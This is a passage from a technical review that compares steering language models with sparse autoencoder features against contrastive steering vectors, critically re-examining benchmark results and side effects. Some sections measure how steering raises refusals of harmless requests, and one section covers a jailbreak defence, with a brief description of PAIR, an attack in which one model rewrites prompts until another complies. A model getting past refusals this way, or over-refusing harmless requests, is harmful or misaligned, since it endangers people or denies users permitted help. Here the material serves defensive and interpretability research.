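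Only some of the simple methods in AXBENCH steer better than sparse autoencoders, despite its subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Linear artificial tomography, the principal component, the linear probe and the supervised steering vector all had labelled examples available, yet steered worse than an SAE feature. The probe detects concepts as well as any method in the table but hardly steers. AXBENCH also has no random direction for comparison. Some of its labels describe common words or kinds of token that may turn up in any answer, so even a useless edit might score above zero. This could explain part of the scores in the lower rows.

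All of these figures come from adding the feature's decoder direction. Clamping averaged only 0.088, but most of the loss was in the small model, where it scored about 0.06 at both layers. At layer 31 of the larger model, clamping scored 0.120 and addition scored 0.140. Wu and colleagues also found that clamping at a very low value had much the same effect as clamping at a very high one, raising the concept score and lowering the instruction score. This is odd because a clamp at a low value should barely change a token on which the feature is inactive. It would make sense if their code, like their printed formula, leaves out the threshold, because the edit could then be large even when the target is small.

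### How much of the gap comes from the labels

Drawing the concepts from feature labels can put SAEs at a disadvantage, although it seems to favor them by guaranteeing that the dictionary has a feature for every concept. Suppose a feature labeled "fairness" is really active on fair weather. Turning it up produces text about sunshine, and the judge gives it a zero for fairness. Difference-in-means doesn't have this problem because GPT-4o mini wrote its examples from the label, so they are about fairness even if the label is wrong for the feature.

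Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the features performed poorly partly because automatic labelling is limited. The benchmark is still a reasonable test for a researcher who searches Neuronpedia for "fairness" and uses whatever features she finds, since bad labels will affect her too. But it is a poor test of how strongly a well-chosen feature can steer.

One row of the table is a first attempt to correct for the labels, using features that Wu and colleagues chose with labelled examples. These features recognised the concepts much better, raising the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. They were no better at making the model write about the concepts, and the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

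Part of that jump in detection may be an artefact. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on the same test, and Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical quirks of text written by language models. A feature chosen on the same examples could also be picking up those quirks. But other work supports the result for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests the common practice of ranking features by how closely their activation tracks a behaviour and steering with the top few. Across several steering methods and tasks, the top-ranked features were not the best for steering. Other features with directions close to a linear probe's often steered about as well, which suggests that a concept's influence is spread over several related features. This is one reason to build a vector from many features instead of picking one.

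### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggest why a feature that detects a concept well can be a poor steering direction. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to what the model has read, from output features, which mainly influence what it writes next, and they measure the two roles separately.

Both measures start from the tokens that a feature would promote if the model's last step read its decoder direction directly. This trick, called the logit lens, gives a list of 20 tokens for each feature. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on its list. For the output score, the researchers run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. They then look at the token on the list that the model now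 ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the model's vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the model gets

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with the edit minus $P$ without it. Computing it takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

A feature in layer 8 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it at medium strength had little effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, made the model describe a girl with messy hair in a sentence that otherwise read normally.

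Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of the two Gemma models. Most features in the first half of the layers had high input scores, and most in the last third had high output scores. Few features scored high on both measures, and those in the layers between scored low on both.

They then steered with these features and counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all the features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random instead did not change the average. The output score and the count use the same list of tokens, which weakens this evidence. It shows that a feature that raises the probability of "hair" after one prompt also produces the word "hair" after other prompts.

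AXBENCH is a more independent test because its judge checks for the concept in the label. The table shows the scores for the 9-billion-parameter model. Arad and colleagues copied the last three rows from Wu and colleagues' original results without rerunning the methods.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
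| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. Much of that improvement came before filtering. At layer 31, rerunning the unfiltered features raised their score from 0.140 to 0.387, and filtering then added about a fifth. The researchers suggest that they drew different test instructions or that the judge is unstable. Either would affect the other methods too, but nobody knows how much rerunning difference-in-means would change its score of 0.158. At layer 20, the unfiltered features still scored slightly below difference-in-means, even after the rerun.

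The filter also changes which concepts are included in the average. Suppose the features for 100 of the 500 concepts score 1.0 and the other 400 score 0.1, which gives an average of 0.28. A perfect filter would keep only the 100 and raise the average to 1.0 without improving any feature. It is useful to know which concepts features can steer towards, but the baselines in the table are averages over all 500, and difference-in-means may also do better on the easy 100. A researcher who wants to shift one particular value can't drop that value just because its feature has a low output score. The filter helps her only when she has several candidate features to choose from.

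The claim that the filtered features reach "90.7%" of the best method's score at layer 20 is also a little generous, because it compares them with LoRA, which scored 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, and the features reach 87% of that score. The difference is minor, and ReFT-r1 needs labelled examples for every concept, whereas the output score needs none.

The output score has a more serious limitation for values, because it favors features that make particular words more likely. Most of those features are in the later layers. A model steered towards hair will say "hair", but a model that gives more weight to tradition may show it by recommending that someone stay near their parents, without using any word that a list of 20 tokens would contain. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, yet Templeton and colleagues looked for abstract concepts in those layers, and AnthropicLocated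 the pro-life feature that shifted Claude's answers there too. A strict filter on output score could discard such features.

### Relabelling the features

Jørgensen and Hansen responded to AXBENCH by replacing the feature labels with Stack Exchange tags. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, filtered the features with a version of the output score, and took the 50 best matches from each of 11 forums, including cooking, law, politics and sports. They then tested each feature by clamping it in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using layers 17 and 32. In several forums, the features scored about as high as LoRA did in AXBENCH, roughly 0.6.

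Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments do not support their title's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, because they took the LoRA and difference-in-means scores from the original paper. Those scores come from other layers and, more importantly, from other concepts. The new labels are tags such as "baseball", which are probably easier to work into an answer than automatic labels describing patterns of tokens. Prompting also improved clearly when they reran it on the new labels. If the new labels made prompting easier, they would probably have helped LoRA and difference-in-means too.

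Jørgensen and Hansen respond to this objection by pointing to the concept score, the only part of the overall score that depends on the label. Features scored far below prompts on it with Neuronpedia's labels, but the gap mostly closed with the new labels. Easier labels alone would raise both methods' scores but wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap. Features still scored lower than prompts overall, so the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as damaging the model in a controlled way.

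A second check separates the choice of features from the choice of labels. The features their method had selected still steered better than randomly chosen ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the method picks better features for steering, whatever the label. Surprisingly, this held without the output score, which made only a modest difference, whereas Arad and colleagues report large gains from it at layer 20. Perhaps a feature that is active on most posts about baseball and few others already tends to make the model write about baseball.

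Jørgensen and Hansen also say that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, whereas they tuned it for each one. That would explain much of the improvement if it were true, but it seems to be mistaken. Wu and colleagues say they chose the best strength for each method and concept separately, and they plot the distribution of those strengths. However, Jørgensen and Hansen did use 20 instructions per feature instead of ten, and in repeated cross-validation they chose the strength on 15 and scored it on the other five. Their choice is less likely to go wrong by chance than one based on five instructions, as in Wu and colleagues' study. Difference-in-means would benefit from the larger sample too.

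Little of the improvement came from tuning. When they clamped 100 random features, using the features' Neuronpedia labels and the same tuning, the scores were broadly in line with those in AXBENCH. Wu and colleagues had found that clamping did much worse than addition, but here clamping, with the encoder's constant and threshold in place, roughly matched the earlier scores for addition. This isn't a clean test because the layers and SAEs were different, but it makes a fault in the earlier clamping code more likely.

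The relabelled features are strong evidence that features can steer well towards common topics, but it is less clear whether they steer better than difference-in-means. Difference-in-means would have to nearly double its AXBENCH score at layer 20 of the same model to match their score of about 0.6. Easier concepts and better tuning might achieve that, but no one has shown that they would. The result may also be particular to Gemma, since Jørgensen and Hansen tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs and could not steer it well. In that same Llama model, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's contrastive vectors moved the values in written advice about as much as a prompt did.

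### Do features that are easier to explain steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with clear meanings also have clear effects, on a larger scale than anyone before them. They trained 90 SAEs on three models (the two Gemma models and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5), using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

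The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can label a feature and then use the label to predict which new texts will activate it. To score steering, the researchers used the AXBENCH procedure on 100 features from each SAE. Each SAE has an average for both scores, and the question is whether the SAEs rank in the same order on both.

More interpretable SAEs tended to steer better, but the link was weak. The rank correlation between the two scores, Kendall's $\tau$, was 0.298. This is the share of SAE pairs that the scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a $\tau$ of 0.54 at around 50 active features, and disappeared in the densest ones, although each of those groups has only 15 SAEs.

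This result compares whole SAEs, but a researcher who wants to shift a value usually has one SAE and must choose among its features. The study's figures don't show whether the best-explained features within an SAE are the best or the worst for steering, because two SAEs with the same average interpretability could differ on this.

Wang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose features. They turn a feature up and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes. For the $k$ most likely tokens, with probabilities $p_j$, they compute

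$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} \log p_j$$

and take the difference between the value with the edit and the value without it. A feature that makes the model much more certain or much less certain counts as influential. Like the output score, this needs no examples, but it also doesn't consider which words become more likely.

| Features used | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
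| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both ways of choosing features roughly doubled the score. The same researchers ran all three conditions, so the gain from choosing features by output score is better established here than in the original paper. The new measure beat the output score by 41%, 37% and 13% in the three models. These average about 30%, so the 52.5% that Wang and colleagues report is presumably an average over individual SAEs.

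They also grouped the features into tiers by how much they changed the model's confidence, steered with different subsets and kept the best subset for each SAE. If they chose the subsets using the same scores reported in the table, some of the gain is luck. As with the output score, the average covers only concepts that had features left after selection.

The paper claims that interpretability and steering become unrelated once the features have been selected, because $\tau$ falls to −0.07. But this $\tau$ relates an SAE's interpretability to its percentage gain in steering from selection, not to how well it steers afterwards. An SAE that already steered well has less room to gain, so interpretable SAEs could gain no more than others and still steer better after selection.

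The study didn't test contrastive vectors, so it doesn't show whether the selected features would beat them. Its scores of 0.289 and 0.328 for the two Gemma models are a little higher than the 0.239 that difference-in-means averaged in AXBENCH. But the concepts differ between the two studies, and the comparison favours the features because selection had already removed the weakest ones.

### Tasks with a checkable answer

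Xie compared both methods on two kinds of task that don't need a judge, answering in a particular format and solving arithmetic word problems. The contrastive vector and the single SAE feature come from the same activations, recorded with and without an instruction or, for arithmetic, with and without eight worked examples. The formatting tests used the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the arithmetic tests used both Gemma models without instruction tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best single feature for each task. The last column gives the results when Xie used text instead of an edit.

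| Task | Contrastive vector | SAE feature | Text instead of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, a data format | 97.6 | 43.9 | 67.1 (the word "JSON") |
| All lower case | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 (an instruction) |
| All upper case | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 (an instruction) |
| GSM8K arithmetic, 2B model | 13.0 | 18.9 | 18.4 (the word "Since") |
| GSM8K arithmetic, 9B model | 58.7 | 52.2 | 58.2 (the word "First") |
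| SVAMP arithmetic, 9B model | 56.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 (the word "to") |

Neither method was better on every task. The vector did much better on JSON, the feature did better on upper case, and they were nearly equal on lower case. The percentages suggest there were about 90 test answers, in which case the vector got three more right. The two methods also did about equally well at making the model answer in most of ten other languages.

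A single feature can steer poorly, as it did for JSON. Three features with labels mentioning JSON were among the most active when the instruction was present, but they scored 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%. Even the best did worse than adding the word "JSON" to the prompt. The contrastive vector includes whatever the instruction changed, however many features that involves. Xie suggests that combining several JSON features would do better.

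The best feature for making the model write in upper case had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements. The label is relevant because much of a legal notice is in capitals, but someone searching the labels for "upper case" would not have found it. No single feature could make the model include or avoid a particular word. The most active features were almost the same with and without the instruction, so comparing them didn't identify a feature to use. Contrastive vectors have had some success on that task.

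On arithmetic, the feature beat the vector in seven of eight comparisons, across four sets of problems and two models. Both methods usually beat an unsteered model. On GSM8K, the 9-billion-parameter model went from 22% correct to 52% with the feature and 59% with the vector, the only comparison the vector won. But Xie found that steering with the vector consistently made that model begin its answer with "First", and that adding "First" to the prompt gave nearly the same accuracy. Adding "to" nearly matched the feature's results. In the smaller model, the vector was associated with "If" and the feature with "Since", which starts better solutions than "If". The arithmetic results therefore largely reflect differences between opening words and don't show that features capture reasoning better than contrastive vectors do.

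The feature's lead may also be partly due to tuning. Xie used decaying steering strengths, with different decay rates for the reported 52.2% on GSM8K and 70.8% on SVAMP. Choosing the rate separately for each benchmark raises the scores, and Xie doesn't report the same search for the contrastive vector. The experiment was also run only once. In any case, the vector did poorly on SVAMP, since the model got 64.7% right without steering.

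### From topics to values

The AXBENCH judge checks whether an answer includes a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen print two answers that got full marks for this. With a feature for alcohol turned up, Gemma told a user that "good evening" in French is "bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. Another feature made it propose dinosaur-themed names for a video channel about applying to graduate school. These are good results for the test, but as evidence about values they are closer to the abortion feature, which makes a model mention abortion more often without changing its view. The alcohol feature brought in the subject, but the model probably already held the opinion that people should drink responsibly.

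Contrastive vectors also need different examples for a value than for a topic. For a topic such as baseball, GPT-4o mini can write good positive examples from the label alone, and the negative examples can be about anything else. For a stance, the negative examples need to take the opposite side of the same issue. AXBENCH doesn't use negative examples of that kind, so a researcher who matches her examples carefully might get a better vector than AXBENCH's results suggest. With a sparse autoencoder, she can't improve a feature by writing better examples and can only choose a different feature.

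AXBENCH's rankings may not carry over to values. In AXBENCH, difference-in-means scored about 27% as high as the prompt, and the SAE feature about 18%. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's dilemmas, vectors raised the correlation with a user's values by about 85% as much as the prompt did. In Anthropic's study, the pro-life feature moved answers on abortion by 50 percentage points, and the most effective instructions moved them by 70. The last two studies used different models and measures from AXBENCH, and only the AXBENCH score subtracts marks for damage to the text. Still, it seems easier for an edit to sway a model that is already discussing a dilemma or choosing between two answers than to make it mention baseball in a recipe. If the large gap between prompts and activation methods narrows so much when the target is a value, there is little reason to trust that the much smaller gap between vectors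 and features will remain.

Some of the findings should carry over to values because they don't depend on the target. How well a direction detects something is a poor guide to how well it steers. Wu and colleagues found this for probes and features, and it applies equally to a probe for partisanship or a feature that is active on sermons. Choosing features by their measured effect roughly doubled the features' scores in AXBENCH, and Kang and colleagues found usable value features by testing 25 candidates. The steering strength has to be tuned for every direction. A comparison that tunes it for only one method will favour that method, and one that compares the best feature with an average vector will favour features.

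None of these comparisons targets a value. The nearest ones target refusal and sycophancy. In *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, researchers trained several sets of SAEs on Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model and used steering vectors for these two behaviours to test whether features matter causally. Refusing a request or flattering a user is closer to an attitude than mentioning baseball is, but neither shows how a model weighs one good against another. Abootorabi and colleagues applied an SAE-based method and contrastive activation addition to the same 20 values, but their respective scores of 0.51 and 0.46 describe the geometry of the vectors, not how far each method moved the model's answers. The difference between the scores is also small enough that a different set of questions might reverse it.

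## Which method changes fewer things it was not meant to change?

Neither method consistently has fewer side effects. The best-controlled comparison tested defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) and found that shifting many carefully selected SAE features did less damage than adding a contrastive vector. In other tests the vector did less damage, and clamping a single feature has ruined a model's arithmetic. These experiments targeted refusals, correct answers, topics and tone, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

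### Comparing edits at equal effect

An edit is more specific when it causes less off-target change for a given amount of on-target change. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its scores on standard benchmarks. Control specificity means that properties closely related to the target stay the same, so that raising a model's benevolence, for example, does not change its honesty. Robust specificity means that those related properties also stay the same on unfamiliar kinds of input. Most earlier studies tested only general specificity, and almost none tested robust specificity.

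Off-target change usually grows with steering strength, so any edit looks clean if it is weak enough. Matching the strengths doesn't help, because different methods measure strength in different units. The comparison has to hold the on-target effect fixed. If $s_A(t)$ is the strength at which edit $A$ moves the target by $t$, and $O_A(s)$ is its off-target change at strength $s$, the fair comparison is

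$$O_A\big(s_A(t)\big) \quad\text{against}\quad O_B\big(s_B(t)\big)$$

In an example with invented numbers, one team adds a contrastive vector that raises a model's benevolence score by 24 points and lowers its accuracy on a knowledge test by 8 points. Another team turns up a benevolence feature, which raises the score by 6 points and lowers accuracy by 1 point. The feature seems to have fewer side effects, even relative to its benefit, because the model loses 0.17 points of accuracy per point of benevolence gained, compared with 0.33 for the vector. A third team then runs both edits at several strengths.

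| Gain in benevolence | Accuracy lost with the vector | Accuracy lost with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 | 8 | 16 |

At every matched gain, clamping the feature reduces accuracy twice as much as adding the vector. The feature looked cleaner only because the second team applied it weakly. Dividing the accuracy loss by the gain didn't correct for this, because the loss in this example grows with the square of the gain, so any edit looks better per point when it is weak. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) makes a similar assumption, that for small edits the gain grows in proportion to the edit's strength and the damage grows with its square.

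A researcher can also fix how much damage she will accept and compare how far each edit shifts the model's values within that limit. One edit may cause less damage for a small shift and the other for a large one. An edit may also be unable to produce the larger shift at any strength.

### The cost of clamping one refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of off-target damage in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini and recorded which features were active while the model refused one dangerous request. They then clamped candidates from that list and kept the feature that most consistently increased refusals. For comparison, they tried a system prompt with an instruction to consider safety, and attention steering, which makes the model attend more to that instruction.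 The table gives percentages. The two refusal rows come from WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| | No edit | System prompt | Attention steering | Feature clamped at 10 | Feature clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 56.4 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
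| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K arithmetic accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Clamping the feature at 10 raised refusals of harmful requests by 32 points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful requests by only 5 more points but refusals of harmless ones by 28 more, and it halved GSM8K accuracy.

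O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusing to answer doesn't explain the model's loss of accuracy. The steered model did, however, become much more likely to choose option C on MMLU. When they clamped a feature that makes the model bring up Western philosophy, accuracy could fall even more than it did with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from clamping a feature hard, not from anything special about refusal.

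In the table, attention steering and the clamp at 10 happened to produce almost the same refusal rate on harmful requests, so their side effects can be compared directly. The clamped model refused harmless requests 16 points less often, while attention steering preserved more of the TruthfulQA score. MMLU and GSM8K scores were similar. The system prompt can't be compared with either method in this way because it had a much smaller effect on harmful requests. A fair test would compare it with a weaker clamp that also produces a 69.5% refusal rate on those requests.

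O'Brien and colleagues found that feature clamping can have unintended effects, but they didn't test a contrastive vector, so their results don't show that one would have had fewer. The side effects also vary by model. When they clamped a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful WildGuard requests rose by 20 points and refusals of harmless ones by only 9, but GSM8K accuracy still fell from 79% to 61%.

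### Many features against one vector

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, made the comparison that O'Brien and colleagues left out. Their method, CC-Delta, compares the SAE's feature values on the tokens shared by a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak prompt, and uses a statistical test to keep the features that the jailbreak shifts consistently. While the model runs, the method adds the average shift in those features, in the direction of the plain request. The main baseline is contrastive activation addition at the same layer, with the average difference between the two kinds of prompt as the vector.

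The researchers scored safety by how rarely and how weakly the model complied with harmful requests. They measured utility with MMLU, a test of instruction following called IFEval, and a judge's rating of fluency. They then set several limits on utility loss and, for each one, chose the settings that gave the most safety without any of the three utility measures falling by more than that limit. This let them compare the methods at the same maximum loss of utility.

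CC-Delta had a better trade-off than the vector in all four models, which were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. It preserved utility better in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and utility measure and tied in the other, MMLU in Llama. It also did better on attacks that the researchers had not used to select the features, with an especially large lead in Llama, where utility collapsed under the vector. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works, CC-Delta did better in all four models.

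The comparison has some weaknesses. CC-Delta has two settings to tune, the number of features and the strength, while the vector has only one, so the search had more chances to find a good combination for CC-Delta. The utility score also covers only general specificity, not refusals of harmless requests, which rose faster than refusals of harmful ones when O'Brien and colleagues clamped their feature at 10.

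Assogba and colleagues also found that working with SAE features was not enough. When they removed both the token matching and the statistical selection on Llama, leaving roughly a contrastive vector computed on feature values, safety was high but utility collapsed. When they added token matching to the ordinary vector, its safety score stopped improving as the strength rose. The gain seems to come from selecting features carefully, which requires separate features to select from.

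### Diffusion language models

Zhou and colleagues compared features and vectors in four diffusion language models, which start with masked or scrambled text and refine all positions over many steps, whereas ordinary language models write one token after another. They steered toward positive sentiment, the topic of sport, and a more formal or informal style. A classifier scored how strongly each text showed the target, from 0 to 100%, and a judge model rated fluency from 1 to 5. The table averages the three targets. Both edits were constant over all steps.

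| Model | Target score with features | Target score with vector | Fluency, no edit | Fluency with features | Fluency with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5 | 69.9 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| SEDD | 97.7 | 97.1 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| LLaDA | 95.0 | 52.8 | 3.56 | 2.56 | 3.41 |
| DREAM | 99.5 | 95.5 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.96 |

The features clearly did better than the vector in MDLM, with a higher target score and more fluent text. In SEDD, the two methods reached almost the same target score, and the vector did slightly less damage. In DREAM, the vector's target score was 4 points lower, but its text was much more fluent.

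The problem in the invented example also occurred with LLaDA. The vector produced more fluent text, but its target score was 52.8%, compared with 95.0% for the features and 35.1% without any edit. For each method, Zhou and colleagues had chosen the strength with the highest target score that kept the text acceptable, so a stronger vector apparently wouldn't have helped. To learn which method has fewer side effects, someone would have to weaken the feature edit until it also scored about 53%.

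Zhou and colleagues did match the effect when they compared two schedules for editing the same features. One applied the edit equally at every step, and the other concentrated it on the steps where the target usually takes shape. At the same strength, the concentrated schedule produced equally good or better text in 97.5% of comparisons, partly because it applies less editing in total. When the schedules were matched by target score, it produced better text in 82.2% of comparisons. When they were matched by text quality, it had the higher target score in only 46.7%. These two matched comparisons should favor the same schedule. Perhaps they don't because the target score levels off at high strengths, so edits that do very different amounts of damage can get nearly the same score.

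### Counting the answers that get worse

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, measure unintended changes one answer at a time. Their main version selects one SAE feature per layer, the one whose activity while the model answers correlates best with answering correctly, and adds its decoder direction. The side-effect ratio is the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{answers that became wrong}}{\text{answers that became wrong} + \text{answers that became right}}$$

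On MMLU, Gemma 2 2B answered 52.2% of questions correctly without an edit, 55.5% with the features and 55.8% after fine-tuning. The features corrected 697 wrong answers and made 182 correct ones wrong, so 21% of these changes were for the worse. Fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and made 1,108 wrong, so 41% were for the worse. Both methods had a net gain of a little over 500 correct answers, but fine-tuning changed about three times as many answers.

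The contrastive vector corrected 515 answers and spoiled 186, a ratio of 0.27. That is much closer to the features' ratio than to fine-tuning's, though the vector also gained fewer correct answers on balance. On the other seven benchmarks the vector's ratio was higher than the features', sometimes much higher, but the figures are hard to trust. For BBQ questions with enough information to settle the answer, one of Cho and colleagues' tables shows the vector raising accuracy from 75.4% to 76.3%. Another shows it spoiling 1,014 answers and correcting 612, which would have lowered accuracy. On other benchmarks, such as GSM8K, the vector corrected no answers, which suggests that it failed to steer toward the target. In that case there is no on-target effect to match.

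The ratio also covers only the benchmark that the edit is meant to improve. An edit that corrected 500 MMLU answers without spoiling any would score a perfect 0, even if it also made the model refuse every request for medical advice. Cho and colleagues measured a side effect of this kind in their test of steering strength, where they steered the same model to refuse harmful requests and counted how often it refused harmless ones that look similar.

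| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 2.4 | 52.2 |
| Half the default | 54.6 | 9.5 | 52.3 |
| Default | 60.4 | 21.9 | 52.0 |
| 1.5 times the default | 60.4 | 36.7 | 51.4 |
| Twice the default | 7.5 | 6.5 | 49.9 |

Cho and colleagues describe the gain as targeted rather than indiscriminate refusal. At the default strength, however, refusals rose by 14 points for harmful requests and by 19.5 for harmless ones, while MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Checking only a knowledge benchmark would therefore have made this edit look very specific.

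### Predicting side effects before steering

Researchers usually discover side effects by steering a model and then checking what changed. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them from properties of the feature that take little compute to measure and don't require steering. These properties include how closely the feature's decoder direction lines up with its nearest neighbours, how often and how strongly the feature is active, which other features are active at the same time, and how much its direction would directly change the model's scores for possible next tokens.

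There is a simple reason why such properties might work. If $d_f$ is the decoder direction, $\alpha$ the strength and $g_j$ the direction to which a feature $j$ in a later layer is most sensitive, a small edit changes feature $j$ by approximately

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, g_j\cdot d_f$$

A direction that overlaps with many others should therefore disturb many later features.

Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured the consistency and spread of the effects. Consistency is how similar the effect on next-token scores is across texts. Spread is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than a small threshold. A regression then predicted both measures for features not used to fit it. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values, leaving out predictors based on how strongly the feature is normally active.

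| Model | Consistency | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

If the values roughly follow bell curves, correlations of this size mean that the forecast is right about which of two features has less spread 63 to 72% of the time. But features with stronger effects also have larger raw spread, so part of this success may come from predicting strength. Duan checked for this in a second test by dividing the spread by the size of the effect and comparing features with similar predicted effects.

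This test used new texts and 25 to 32 features per group. In GPT-2, the features that Duan's method predicted to be clean were more consistent than those it predicted to be messy, and had 13% less spread. In Pythia they were more consistent but did not have less spread. In Llama they had 26% less spread but were no more consistent, and in Gemma they had only 4% less spread. The best single predictor was crowding in GPT-2 and the direct effect on next-token scores in Llama. A researcher would therefore have to steer a few hundred features in her own model and SAE before she could use the forecast to screen the rest.

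For values, the measure of spread has a further problem because it counts every later feature that moves, whether or not the movement is a mistake. A benevolence feature that also raises a universalism feature would increase the measured spread, although Schwartz's theory predicts this effect. Duan also used a single steering strength for most tests and didn't measure accuracy or attitudes, so a low spread doesn't guarantee that the model's answers on other subjects stay the same.

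### Which costs can a sparse edit reduce?

Off-target change has at least three sources: the size of the edit, links between concepts, and a badly chosen direction.

A large edit can do harm whatever its direction. The damage from the philosophy feature fits this, as does the usable range that Anthropic's 29 features shared. A sparse edit reduces this harm only if it achieves the same effect with a smaller change, which it can do by leaving out parts of a contrastive vector that don't contribute to the target. But a single feature that captures only part of a value needs a larger change, which cancels the benefit. Assogba and colleagues often needed tens to hundreds of features for a strong defence, so spreading the change over many features may be better than forcing one far beyond its normal range.

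A contrastive vector can pick up other concepts that appear in its examples, as the benevolence vector picked up a warm tone. A sparse edit can leave warmth out if it has a separate feature. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues steered with only the 20 strongest features per target because the weaker sentiment features increasingly changed formality too.

A sparse edit can't remove links that the model makes in later layers. Steering with Anthropic's pro-life feature also shifted answers on immigration, even though the edit used only one direction. CC-Delta's main side effect was worse instruction following, which declined steadily as safety rose, perhaps because many jailbreaks work by getting the model to follow instructions it should ignore.

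A badly chosen direction changes a lot off target and very little on target, and sparsity can make this worse. Accidental differences between the examples usually spoil only part of a contrastive vector, whereas a feature can be entirely wrong, as with the gender-bias feature that increased bias. When Cho and colleagues replaced their selected features with random ones, MMLU accuracy fell to 6.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because the edit stopped the model from giving usable answers.

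However, a researcher can test the features in a sparse edit one at a time and drop those that do harm. Another version of Cho and colleagues' method keeps only the features that improve accuracy on a separate set of questions. On MMLU, this reduced the number of spoiled answers from 182 to 131, though it also corrected fewer. On BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to settle the answer, it reduced the spoiled answers from 70 to none and nearly doubled the corrected ones. But this check measures only accuracy, so it would have kept a feature that improved accuracy and also made the model more deferential to authority.

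## What is gained by building vectors out of features?

A hybrid method uses SAE features to build or clean a steering vector. In the best results so far, hybrids steered a model's political leaning about 16 percentage points more often than an ordinary contrastive vector did. The gain is not reliable, and most studies don't isolate the SAE's contribution, because the hybrid also had extra training or more settings to tune. CC-Delta, the jailbreak defence, is one hybrid. Others use the SAE to filter a vector, restrict the directions a trained vector can use, translate a probe into a vector, measure what a vector does, or determine which tokens to edit.

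### A contrastive vector is already a sum of features

As with clamping, each activation can be written as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error. Subtracting the average over the negative examples from the average over the positive ones then gives

$$v = \sum_j \Delta_j\, d_j + \Delta e$$

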